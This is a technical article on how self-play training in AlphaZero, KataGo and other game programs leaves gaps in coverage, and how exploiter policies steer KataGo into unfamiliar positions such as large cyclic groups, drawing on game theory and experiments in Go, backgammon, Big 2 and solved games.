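# Narrow state coverage in self-play and the unfamiliar positions that exploiters reach

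## Self-play, value estimates and the Go terms needed

Self-play trains a program to play a game by having it play against current or recent copies of itself and learn from the results, so it needs no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned this way, starting from random moves and given only the rules. It outperformed the leading chess program of the time after four hours of training, and the leading program for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, after less than two.

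A program trained by self-play learns only from positions that its own games produce. An opponent that plays differently can lead it into unfamiliar positions, where it may badly misjudge who is winning. The best-studied case is in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs that beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, but lose to human amateurs. Researchers have looked for the same fault in simulated robots and in programs that play poker and the video game Dota 2.

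### The training loop

At the centre of AlphaZero is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. Its input is a board position *s*, and it has two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The first, **p**, gives each move a probability. The second, the value estimate *v*, is a single number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win) that estimates the expected result from *s*.

To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts from the position on the board and walks down the tree, at every branching taking the move *c* with the highest score. In KataGo, whose search follows AlphaZero's closely, the score is, as Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, sets it out,

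$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here *V(c)* is the average predicted result over the positions searched so far beneath *c*, *P(c)* is the network's probability for *c*, and *N(c)* is the number of previous passes through *c*. The first term favours moves with good predicted results, and the second favours moves with a high probability and few passes. When the walk reaches a position that is not in the tree, the program adds it, runs the network on it and uses the resulting value to update the averages for the positions above it.

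After a set number of passes the program picks a move, usually at random with odds that follow how many passes each move received. Call these odds **π**. They normally make a stronger player than **p** does, because **p** is a first guess and **π** is the same guess after a look at the replies. The same program then moves for the other side, and so on to the end of the game, when the rules fix the result *z*. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

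$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

on positions from such games. The first term penalises the gap between the predicted and the actual result, the second the gap between the network's move probabilities and the search's, and the third (where *c* is now just a constant) keeps the parameters small. The adjusted network plays the next games. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, describes the circle without symbols in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*: search turns the network into a stronger player, and training teaches the network to predict what the stronger player does.

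Wu points out that a whole game provides only one noisy win or loss for training the value estimate, while the search provides a target for the move probabilities on turn after turn. He therefore had KataGo's network also predict the final score and the final owner of each point on the board. After a loss, the training error is then concentrated in the region that the network misjudged, which the result alone would not identify.

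The program trains *v* on the results of games against itself, so no outside opponent takes part. In KataGo's original run, each new network was also tested against its predecessor and had to win at least 100 of 200 games to replace it. Search can correct a poor first guess about a move, but it relies on value estimates further down the tree. If those are also wrong, more search averages more wrong estimates until the tree reaches the end of the game or positions that the network judges correctly.

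### KataGo and visits

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) call KataGo the strongest open-source Go program in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Its original training run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and produced about 4.2 million games. Volunteers have continued the training since November 2020, and KataGo's training site listed about 106 million further games by autumn 2026. Until August 2026, the project generated its games with convolutional networks, which process the board mainly through small neighbourhoods. It then switched to transformers. The KataGo networks that Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues attacked are all convolutional and date from May 2024 or before.

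Researchers measure KataGo's search in *visits*, the number of positions that the tree search evaluates before the program chooses a move. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits for a KataGo network from late 2023. Wu's 2019 test matches used 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that a 2022 network with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players, and that ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Without search, the program plays directly from its move probabilities, and the same 2022 network is then about as good as a top-100 European player.

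### Coverage and exploitability

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a move, or a probability for each possible move, to every position. The *visitation distribution* of a set of policies is how often each position occurs when they play each other. Silver and colleagues measured a small part of AlphaZero's visitation distribution by plotting, over the course of training, the share of its self-play games that contained each of the twelve most popular human chess openings.

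*Coverage* is the extent to which the training data contains the positions the agent will later be tested on. A chess program trained only on games that open with the king's pawn has poor coverage for a tournament full of queen's-pawn players. An *off-distribution position* is a legal position that rarely or never appears in the training data, such as a typical queen's-pawn middlegame for that program.

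Taken literally, this last definition covers nearly every position. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible states in Go, while KataGo's public run has recorded about 5.4 billion rows of training data. Almost any position in the middle of a new game is therefore absent from that data. The network can still handle most new positions because they resemble old ones in the respects that matter. Gaps in the data do harm when a *kind* of position is missing, and anyone who claims this has to define the kind before counting examples of it.

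The remaining terms come from game theory, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to illustrate them. A *best response* to an opponent is the strategy that earns the most against that opponent: paper, against someone who always throws rock. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by changing alone; in rock-paper-scissors, both players throw each shape a third of the time. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game, i.e. the result under perfect play, whatever the opponent does. *Exploitability* measures how far an agent's strategy σ falls short of that guarantee:

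$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \max_{\tau}\, u(\tau, \sigma) - u^{*}$$

where *u*(τ, σ) is the average payoff to an opponent who plays τ against σ, and *u*\* is the game's value to that opponent. Suppose that a win is worth one point and that somebody throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The game's value is zero, so this person's exploitability is 0.25.

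Nobody can compute a best response in a game as large as Go, so researchers instead train an *exploiter*, or adversarial policy, whose only task is to beat one fixed agent, the *victim*, by legal play. The exploiter need not play well against anyone else, just as a player who always throws paper does well against people who favour rock but loses every round to scissors. An exploiter's results give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If it wins 90% of games with colours drawn at random, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.4 in winning probability, which is 0.9 minus the 0.5 expected if both sides played perfectly. A failed attempt to train an exploiter is much weaker evidence about the victim's exploitability, since a better exploiter may exist.

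Wang and colleagues give some reasons to expect self-play to leave few weaknesses to exploit. Idealised versions of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, and ordinary training should already have fixed the weaknesses that are easy to find. But they also note that self-play may not converge in games where strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Stones, liberties and loops

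In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, which is 19 by 19 in the standard game. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a *group*, and the empty intersections next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones from the board. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*. At the end, players score one point for each intersection they occupy or surround, and White receives a bonus, the *komi*, for moving second. Games between programs end after two passes in a row and are scored automatically, whereas human players would first agree which stones are doomed and remove them.

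An *eye* is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. An enemy stone there would have no liberties, so the opponent can play in an eye only if the move captures something. A group with two separate eyes can never be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. The stones around a *false* eye belong to pieces that connect only through the eye itself, so the opponent can force the owner to fill the eye by threatening one of the pieces. In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives the usual rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. When two enemy groups enclose or press on each other and neither has two eyes, the players often enter a *capturing race*, each filling the other's liberties. The group with more liberties usually wins, though a single eye can outweigh a lead in liberties.

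A *ko* is a position in which the players could keep recapturing forever. Black takes one stone, White takes the capturing stone back, and the board is as it was before. The basic ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, so a player who wants to recapture must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. The broader *superko* rule forbids a return to any earlier board position (in one variant, only if the same player would be to move again).

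A *cyclic group* is a connected group that forms a closed loop. Eight stones around one empty point already form a loop, but they only make an eye. KataGo has trouble with large loops that have enemy stones inside. In a constructed example, 18 black stones form the border of a rectangle six points by five, enclosing twelve points. Inside, eight white stones surround one empty point, which is their eye, and the other three points form an empty column along one side. The white stones cannot escape and have no room for a second eye, so they look dead. They are dead as long as the black ring has plenty of outside liberties, because Black can fill the column, then the eye, and capture them.

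Now suppose White has filled every point around the outside of the ring with safe stones. The ring's only liberties are the three points of the column. Black can no longer capture the inner stones, because a black stone on the last point of the column would leave Black's own ring without a liberty while White still had the eye. White can fill the column undisturbed and capture the entire ring, even though the inner white stones seemed dead. Black had to act earlier, by capturing the inner group while outside liberties remained, breaking through the white wall, or linking the ring to safe black stones elsewhere. The cyclic groups in real games are less tidy and often much larger, but they have the same three layers: a small enemy group, the ring around it, and the enemy wall around the ring.

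The rule of thumb for false eyes can also fail when a group forms a loop. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, the loop passes through two eyes that both look false. Each half of the loop borders both eyes, so the opponent cannot capture either half without filling both, and the group lives. Wu says that humans also misjudge this shape at first, but usually learn it quickly once it is explained.

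### The claim under test

The explanation is that self-play data contains none, or almost none, of certain positions that an opponent can force, and that this omission causes the program to fail in them. Tseng and colleagues propose a version of it for cyclic groups. They suggest that playing only against an equally strong opponent that reasons identically may discourage exploration, and that the network may settle on a way of judging groups that fails on loops. They reached this explanation largely by elimination, after a program they had built on a different type of network lost to the same class of attack, and they call self-play only a "likely remaining candidate". Wu, who has studied KataGo's mistakes for years, accepts that looped groups are very rare in its training data but thinks this is only part of the cause.

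A position might be missing from the training data and do no harm, because the network generalizes correctly from other positions. A network might also keep misjudging a kind of position after training on many examples of it, in which case rarity was at most part of the problem. Counting positions in the training games can show whether a kind of position is rare. Finding out whether rarity causes the misjudgment requires experiments that change the training data and then test the retrained network against a new exploiter.

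## How self-play decides which positions enter the training data

Which positions a self-play program trains on depends on its own move probabilities, and these change as it learns.

### The probability of reaching a position

Call a sequence of moves from the start of the game a *line*. Let σ(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the trained agent plays move *a* in position *s*, and τ(*a* | *s*) the same probability for its opponent. The probability that a game follows a particular line *h* is the product of the probabilities of its moves:

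$$P(h) = \prod_{t \in O} \tau(a_t \mid s_t)\;\prod_{t \in A} \sigma(a_t \mid s_t)\;\prod_{t \in C} p(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here *O* is the set of the opponent's turns, *A* the set of the agent's turns, and *C* the set of chance events, such as dice rolls, with probabilities *p* that the rules fix. Go has no chance events, so the third product drops out. Several lines can lead to the same position, so the probability of reaching *s* is a sum over all of them:

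$$d(s) = \sum_{h \to s} P(h)$$

The probabilities of all positions together form the visitation distribution. In self-play, τ and σ are the same policy. An exploiter replaces τ and leaves σ unchanged.

Suppose that a line needs ten attacking moves, each of which the trained policy plays 2% of the time, and ten replies, each of which it plays 80% of the time. Self-play reaches the end of this line with probability 0.02<sup>10</sup> × 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>−18</sup>. An exploiter that always plays the attacking moves gets there with probability 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.107, roughly one game in nine. The victim plays exactly as it did in training, so the difference, a factor of about 10<sup>17</sup>, comes entirely from the attacking moves. If the victim played each of the ten replies only 2% of the time, even an exploiter that always plays the attacking moves would reach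 the end of the line only about once in 10<sup>17</sup> games.

KataGo's roughly 110 million self-play games would almost certainly not include this exact line, but they could include many positions of the same kind. If the attacker can play the ten moves in any order at the same odds, the 3.6 million possible orders have a combined probability of about 4 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. The shape could also appear elsewhere on the board, with a different outline or at a later stage of the game. About 900 billion lines as unlikely as the first would produce one such position per million games, and Go allows that many lines. After two or three unusual stones, the policy may also give the next one a probability much higher than 2%. Multiplying probabilities along one line therefore cannot show that a kind of position, such as a large cyclic group, is rare.

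The policy also changes during training, so the data mixes positions reached by many successive networks. The first networks play almost at random and can produce shapes that strong players never make, but those games soon leave the training data. In KataGo's original run, Wu drew training samples from a moving window of recent data. By the end, the window had grown to about 22 million samples, out of about 241 million that the run had produced, so more than nine tenths had dropped out.

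### How low estimates escape correction

When a trained policy gives a move a probability of only 2%, it is usually because earlier searches rated the move poorly. Avoiding the move loses little if those ratings were right, but if they were wrong, avoiding it also prevents the games that would have exposed the mistake.

The tree search's scoring formula can keep a position nearly absent from the training data. Suppose a search makes 1,000 passes, and the network assigns a probability of 90% to its top move and 1% to another move, whose predicted result is 0.2 lower on a scale from −1 to +1. The formula sends one pass through the less likely move. The move's bonus for being rarely visited then halves and no longer makes up for its lower value, so the remaining passes go elsewhere. One pass in 1,000 gives the move a 0.1% chance of being played, and training then pulls the network's probability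 for it down from 1% towards 0.1%. This makes later searches even less likely to try it. Hardly any games continue from the position after the move, so that position's value estimate changes mainly as a side effect of training on other positions.

Wu noticed a version of this problem in informal tests. KataGo adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of a search, which sometimes promotes a good move that the network had overlooked. If the first evaluation of that move was poor, the search dropped it again and the move stayed undiscovered. Wu's remedy was to force a minimum number of passes through every move that had received at least one:

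$$n_{\text{forced}}(c) = \sqrt{2\,P(c)\,\textstyle\sum_{c'} N(c')}$$

This gives the 1% move in the example five passes instead of one. If the move still looks bad, KataGo removes the extra passes from the training target so the network does not learn to imitate them. The extra passes help only if the network correctly judges the positions they reach.

Some programs narrow their play further. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, describe a common form of AlphaZero that picks moves at random only for the first few turns and then always plays the move with the most passes. From then on, every other move has probability zero unless noise changes which move gets the most passes. The probability of a line is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so a single zero removes the whole line, just as a poker program never trains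 on a bet size that its designers left out. Trudeau and Bowling counted the distinct positions that their program visited at each depth in Connect Four. The curve bent abruptly at move ten, where the program stopped choosing moves at random.

Random openings and exploration noise add variety to the training data only near normal play. KataGo draws its first few moves from the network's own probabilities, sometimes branches off with a different move, and adds noise at the root of its full searches. After each departure, however, the same policy plays both sides.

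A more forceful change is to start games from positions other than the opening. Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, starts some games from positions saved from earlier games or searches. On a 9 by 9 Go board, its final networks won 64% to 67% of their games against ordinary AlphaZero networks trained for the same number of steps. They also predicted results better, with a mean squared error of 0.21 to 0.24 against AlphaZero's 0.29, even in games that began from the empty board. Trudeau and Bowling partly credit the wider range of positions. However, games that start in the middle are shorter, so Go-Exploit also had about twice as many game results to learn from per training step, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

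Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, restarted games from positions where the search's value estimates had differed most from the eventual result. They applied this to a strong 9 by 9 network that had almost stopped improving. After 40 more rounds, its win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%, while ordinary AlphaZero training and Go-Exploit brought no improvement. So the network still had mistakes that games from the empty board were no longer correcting. But the new starting positions came from the program's own games and search trees, so a position that the search never examines would still be missing. Tsai and colleagues did not train an exploiter against the improved network.

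### Dice in backgammon

Backgammon was the first game in which self-play produced a program close to the best humans. The game's two players roll dice and race their pieces in opposite directions round a board. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, built at IBM in the early 1990s, used a neural network to estimate the result of each position and always played the move with the highest estimate, with no random exploration. In a game without chance, a fixed network that chose moves this way would play the same game every time.

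Dice prevented that by supplying the variety that the policy lacks. There are 21 different rolls of two dice, so four turns can bring up to 194,481 sequences of rolls, and the policy cannot push the chance product in the formula for *P(h)* towards zero. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) counted this among the main reasons for the program's success. He warned that without dice, self-play might visit only a narrow range of positions and produce "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results" within that range. He cited such failures in checkers and Go, and suggested that programs for games without chance should randomise their starting positions or their moves. Schraudolph and colleagues had already randomised moves in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, where their program began with random moves and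 shifted gradually towards the ones it rated best.

In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), Tesauro noted that a network trained on its own games has to perform against players whose styles lead to different positions. But his experiments also showed an advantage of self-play. He trained other networks to imitate his own choices in more than 15,000 positions, and they picked up his blocking style, which often led them into complicated positions that they could not evaluate. The self-play network preferred to run and attack, and it had practised the positions that this style produces. It won 66.2% of its games against a commercial program, Gammontool, while the best imitator won 59.4%. It also beat that imitator in 55% of 10,000 games.

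The same network was poor at races, the phase after the two sides have passed each other and can no longer interfere. It chose the right move in about 65% of 248 racing positions, far less often than networks trained only on races. Backgammon games normally end in races, so they were almost certainly common in its training. Tesauro suspected that the network's design and board encoding mattered more. His result is an early example of a network misjudging positions that appeared regularly in its training.

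Researchers disagree about how much of TD-Gammon's success came from the dice. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair replaced Tesauro's learning method with a very crude one. They started a network with all 3,980 weights at zero and played it against a slightly altered copy. If the copy won enough of a handful of games, they moved the network's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a benchmark program Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair considered their best players roughly equal to Tesauro's 1992 networks, though they had no access to the programs he had tested against. They concluded that TD-Gammon's success came mostly from the game itself, together with an opponent that improves at the same pace.

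Pollack and Blair accept that dice take self-play into a much larger part of backgammon. But other researchers had added randomness to games without chance and had generally not succeeded, so Pollack and Blair looked for a further cause. A self-play program can drift into a kind of collusion, for instance by letting each side win in turn, and then it stops learning. They suggest that backgammon breaks up such patterns through frequent reversals, since a lucky roll can turn the game around until the two sides have passed each other. This remained a hypothesis because they did not vary the rules of backgammon to test it.

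### Training opponents in Big 2

A recent experiment changed the opponents instead of the game. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained networks for a card game in which four players with 13 cards each compete to get rid of their cards first. The shuffled deck adds variety here, as dice do in backgammon. Patwa compared three sets of training opponents:

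- the current network, which played all four seats;
- a mixture of the current network and up to 20 saved earlier versions;
- a fixed, rule-based program called Smart, which filled the other three seats.

Patwa did this for two learning methods, with each run lasting 320,000 games. PPO directly adjusts the probability of each move, raising it when the move turns out better than expected. Monte Carlo Q learns to predict the final score after each move and plays the move with the highest prediction. Afterwards, each network played 1,000 games against three copies of Smart, and the same number against two weaker programs: Greedy, which always plays its weakest legal combination, and Random. Among four equal players, each would win 25% of games on average.

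| Method and training opponents | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, current network | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO, current and earlier versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO, Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, current network | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q, current and earlier versions | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
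| Monte Carlo Q, Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

Training against the current network gave the best result in every column, even against Smart, where one might expect a specialist to win. For PPO, the gap of 5.7 percentage points against Smart is about two and a half times the standard error for 1,000 games each. The gap for Monte Carlo Q, 2.6 points, could easily be due to chance. Patwa trained each network only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

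Patwa hypothesises that because Smart always makes the same choice in the same situation, it may keep steering games through the few kinds of position that its rules favour, while a changing network leads to more varied ones. Patwa did not count the positions in the three sets of training games, as Trudeau and Bowling did for Connect Four. Another, simpler explanation is the amount of training data. When the current network played all four seats, Patwa trained it on the decisions from all four, but training against Smart used the decisions from only one, so the same number of games gave the self-play network about four times as much data.

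Patwa also tested a bonus that rewarded the PPO network for spreading probability over more moves. Without it, the network often gave a single move a probability above 90%, even in the opening, where several plans were reasonable. A moderate bonus raised the win rate against Smart from 37.1% to 43.5%, while one twice as large raised it only to 39.7%. The bonus keeps more lines in the training data, but it also makes the final player less predictable, which is useful in itself when players cannot see one another's cards. Patwa's test opponents all followed fixed rules, so the experiment does not show whether the bonus made the networks harder for an exploiter to beat.

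## Which positions a robust strategy must have learned

A strategy can be unbeatable even if it covers only a small part of the game. The player needs only one good move on each of its turns, and the positions its other moves would lead to never arise. But the opponent may make any legal move, so the player needs an answer to every one, including the bad ones.

A game of ten turns, five for each player, with ten legal moves on every turn, can unfold in 10<sup>10</sup> ways. Once one player commits to a fixed strategy, 100,000 of these games remain possible, one for each sequence of moves by the opponent. If the opponent also commits to a fixed strategy, only one game remains, and a player who has studied only that game is unprepared for the other 99,999.

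Solving a game, i.e. proving who wins under perfect play, requires dealing with positions that self-play rarely reaches. *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) studies 7×7 Killall-Go, a small variant of Go in which Black starts with two stones and wins by killing every white stone. To prove a win for White, the program had to find an answer to every black move, and most of those moves were very poor. A network trained by self-play guided the search by estimating how much work each position would take to prove, but the vast majority of the positions were unlike its training games. Wu and colleagues then trained the network further during the search, on positions from the search itself. Across 16 openings, the program needed on average 23.5% of the time it had needed with the original network. Part of the saving may come from specialisation, since the network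 could forget the rest of the game while the program worked on one opening.

### Learning from a fixed set of games

In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) worked out how much of a game a dataset must cover before a learner can find an equilibrium strategy from it. The learner has only records of past play and cannot play games of its own.

In a single-player game, records of the best policy are enough to learn from, because the learner can assume that any move missing from the data is bad and stay with the moves it knows. This doesn't work with two players, because the learner can't stop its opponent from making unfamiliar moves.

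A game with two choices per player is enough to show the problem. The row player picks Top or Bottom, the column player picks Left or Right, and the table gives the row player's payoff, which the column player wants to keep low. The data contains only two outcomes: (Top, Left) pays 0.5 and (Bottom, Right) pays 0.5. Both of these games fit it:

| | Game 1, Left | Game 1, Right | Game 2, Left | Game 2, Right |
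|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In game 1, Top is safe because it yields at least 0.5 whatever the column player does, while Bottom can yield 0. In game 2, Bottom is safe and Top can yield 0. The equilibrium is (Top, Left) in game 1 and (Bottom, Right) in game 2. The data contains both pairs, so it covers equilibrium play whichever game is real, but the row player still cannot tell which row is safe. Assuming the worst about the missing payoffs doesn't help, because both rows then have a worst case of 0.

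Randomising can reduce the worst-case loss but not eliminate it. If the row player picks Top with probability *p*, the guaranteed payoff is 0.5*p* in game 1 and 0.5(1 − *p*) in game 2. Both games have a value of 0.5, so the row player falls short by 0.5(1 − *p*) in game 1 and by 0.5*p* in game 2. These losses add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. More records of the same two outcomes would not change this bound. It also holds if the column player moves after seeing the row player's choice, as in a game with alternating turns.

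Cui and Du prove their theorem with an example in which only one of the four payoffs is missing. The three known payoffs are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the fourth is either 0 or 1. Whatever pair of strategies a learner picks, their exploitabilities add up to at least 0.25 in one of the two possible games.

*Unilateral coverage* rules out such cases. It requires the data to cover each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy the opponent could play. In game 1, this means every outcome except (Bottom, Right). In the ten-turn game, it means 199,999 of the 10 billion possible games, which is 100,000 for each player's equilibrium strategy minus the one game counted twice. Cui and Du show that no weaker condition on the data is enough, and they give an algorithm that learns an equilibrium when unilateral coverage holds.

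For the row player, the first half of the condition provides data on the equilibrium strategy against all opponents, which shows how badly that strategy can do. The second half provides data on the other strategies against the equilibrium opponent, which shows that none of them does better against that opponent. A player who already has the equilibrium strategy and only has to carry it out needs correct moves only in the positions covered by the first half.

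Cui and Du measure how well a dataset meets the condition with a coefficient:

$$C^{*} = \min_{(\mu^{*},\nu^{*})}\;\max_{\mu,\,\nu,\,h,\,(s,a,b)}\;\max\left\{\frac{d_h^{\mu^{*},\nu}(s,a,b)}{d_h^{\rho}(s,a,b)},\;\frac{d_h^{\mu,\nu^{*}}(s,a,b)}{d_h^{\rho}(s,a,b)}\right\}$$

μ and ν are strategies for the two players, (μ\*, ν\*) is an equilibrium, and ρ is the policy that produced the data. *d<sub>h</sub>*(*s*, *a*, *b*) is the probability that position *s* and moves *a* and *b* occur at step *h*. Each fraction compares how often a situation arises when one side plays its equilibrium strategy with how often it arises in the data. *C*\* is the largest of these fractions, calculated for the equilibrium that makes this maximum smallest. If ρ never produces a situation that can arise when one side plays that equilibrium, *C*\* is infinite.

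For games with alternating turns, the combined exploitability of the learned strategies is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{*} S H^{3}}{n}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where *S* is the number of positions, *H* the number of steps in a game and *n* the number of recorded games. To keep the same guarantee, *n* has to grow in proportion to *C*\*. In the earlier example of ten attacking moves at 2% each, an exploiter reached the end of the line about 10<sup>17</sup> times as often as self-play did. If the agent there were playing an equilibrium strategy, and that equilibrium were the only one, *C*\* for its self-play data would be at least 10<sup>17</sup>.

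Self-play differs from this setting because it keeps gathering data. Suppose game 2 is the real one and a self-play agent favours Top. As soon as its copy tries Right, the agent receives 0 and begins to correct the mistake. But if the copy wrongly expects Right to do badly, it never plays Right and the payoff stays missing from the data, as happens with the low-rated moves in AlphaZero's search.

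Go programs also have two advantages over Cui and Du's learner. A network can generalize from similar positions, while their algorithm treats each position separately. A Go program also has the rules built in, so a search that reaches the end of the game can find a missing result without any data. Either advantage can fill gaps that would be permanent with a fixed dataset.

### Positions that an opponent can force

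An exploiter can use a gap in the training data only if it can steer the game there. An off-distribution position is *forced* if some opponent can reach it with substantial probability against the moves the agent plays, and *unforced* if it arises only through unlikely moves by the agent. Since an exploiter controls only its own moves, the same position may be forced against one program and unforced against another. Positions with large cyclic groups are forced against KataGo, because an exploiter brings them about by legal play from an empty board.

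Wang and colleagues also built by hand a position that Black should win but KataGo sometimes loses. Black's stones stand in several disconnected columns next to a large white group, and Black wins by joining the columns and then capturing the group. Each gap between columns has two empty points. If White plays on one, Black must answer on the other. Otherwise, Black can close any gap. This is trivial for a human, but when KataGo played both sides, it lost as Black 40% of the time.

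This does not mean that an opponent could beat KataGo in 40% of games this way because, as Wang and colleagues point out, KataGo might not allow a constructed board to arise in normal play. Exploitability depends on what an opponent can achieve from the start of the game, so a mistake on a board that KataGo would never help to create does not increase it.

Unfamiliarity may also only partly explain the 40%. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the position is hard because Black has to answer a long series of threats, and a single mistake loses the game. If there were 20 threats and KataGo answered each correctly 97.5% of the time, it would answer all of them correctly in only 60% of games. A small error rate per move is therefore enough to produce the 40%, even without a grossly wrong value estimate.

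*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) describes a systematic way to construct such boards. The method adds one or two stones where they don't affect the result, and looks for placements that cause the program to make a mistake. With two stones, it succeeded in over 90% of cases against networks without search and over 58% against programs that searched 50 positions per move. Wang and colleagues object that the added stones imply KataGo has just chosen what looks like a bad move. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could win more easily, for example by making it resign.

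An unforced position can become a forced one if the network starts to overrate it, because the search then leads the agent towards it and the agent becomes likely to play the moves that reach it. If the network underrates the position instead, the agent avoids it and at worst misses a chance to win.

### Comparing programs with exact solvers

Exact solvers can determine the right move and the true result for small games and some specially constructed Go endgames. Researchers can then look for mistakes that the program's usual opponents don't punish.

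Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe until it reliably drew against a perfect opponent. Because the game is small enough to check every position, they could then compare AlphaZero's value estimates with the true results of all legal positions. The network confidently predicted a loss in some won positions and a win in some lost ones, and its errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. In many of these positions it still gave the winning move the highest probability, so a wrong value does not always lead to a wrong move. However, a perfect opponent is a limited test of robustness because it avoids objectively losing moves, including those that AlphaZero would answer badly.

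Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested KataGo on Go endgames in which most of the board is settled and the remaining fights don't affect one another. Their solver can solve such endgames exactly, even when the solution is more than 60 moves long. In the 22 hardest problems, taken from a book on the mathematics of Go, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. A strong KataGo network found a winning move in 58% of these problems without search and in 74% with 100 visits. In another 126 positions, which came from perfectly played endgames and often had several winning moves, it found one 98% of the time with 100 visits. But when KataGo played such endgames out against the solver with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of them, since a single error can lose the game.

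More search did not reliably help. On the harder problems, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell as Husna and Müller increased the search to 102,400 visits. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo searched that move for a while and then devoted nearly all its visits to a losing one. Husna and Müller trace many of the mistakes to long corridors of similar value, where the network often chooses a simple capture over a slightly more valuable move. These errors are much smaller than the loss of a huge cyclic group, and they decide the game only because the problems leave no margin for error. Husna and Müller did not count how often such corridors appear in KataGo's training games, so their results cannot show whether KataGo makes these mistakes because the positions are rare in training or because they are difficult.

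*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares the moves that Connect Four and Chomp programs choose in their own games with those they choose in positions reached by random play. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. Kong and colleagues trained an ordinary AlphaZero program for each board, and a second one that also learned from a solver's best moves. The table shows how often each program chose one of the solver's best moves.

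| Game and training | Best moves in own games | Best moves from random positions | Own games without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, ordinary | 78.5% | 33 of 56 (58.9%) | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp 9×10, ordinary | 60.9% | 17 of 34 (50.0%) | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp 10×11, ordinary | 47.4% | 14 of 35 (40.0%) | 0 of 60 |
| Connect Four, with solver's moves | 84.9% | 43 of 56 (76.8%) | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp 9×10, with solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 of 34 (100%) | 34 of 60 |
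| Chomp 10×11, with solver's moves | 100% | 29 of 35 (82.9%) | 60 of 60 |

The ordinary programs did worse in random positions on all three boards, as expected if they had learned mainly the positions they usually reach. But only the Connect Four gap is too large for the small samples to explain, and random positions may simply be harder. The Connect Four solver also ranks faster wins above slower ones, so some moves counted as mistakes still win. All these programs had little training, with 14,000 games for Connect Four and 7,000 for each Chomp board.

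Poor coverage of starting positions cannot explain the Chomp results. On both boards, the ordinary program's first move was a mistake in all 60 games, even though every training game begins from that position. A position can be common in the training data and still have misleading results, because both copies of the program make mistakes later in the game. In the Connect Four test games, players won from 117 of the 814 positions that the solver rated as lost for them. Such wins were rarer in Chomp, at 3% to 4%, so they probably don't explain the opening mistakes on their own.

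With the solver's help, the 10×11 Chomp program played all 60 of its own games perfectly but still chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that it may be unreliable in positions that perfect play never reaches. On the 9×10 board, the program made mistakes in its own games but none in 34 random positions, so this explanation needs a larger sample. The 60 games also don't show how the 10×11 program would respond to an opponent who deliberately chose replies that it never tries against itself.

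## How an exploiter steers KataGo into large cyclic groups

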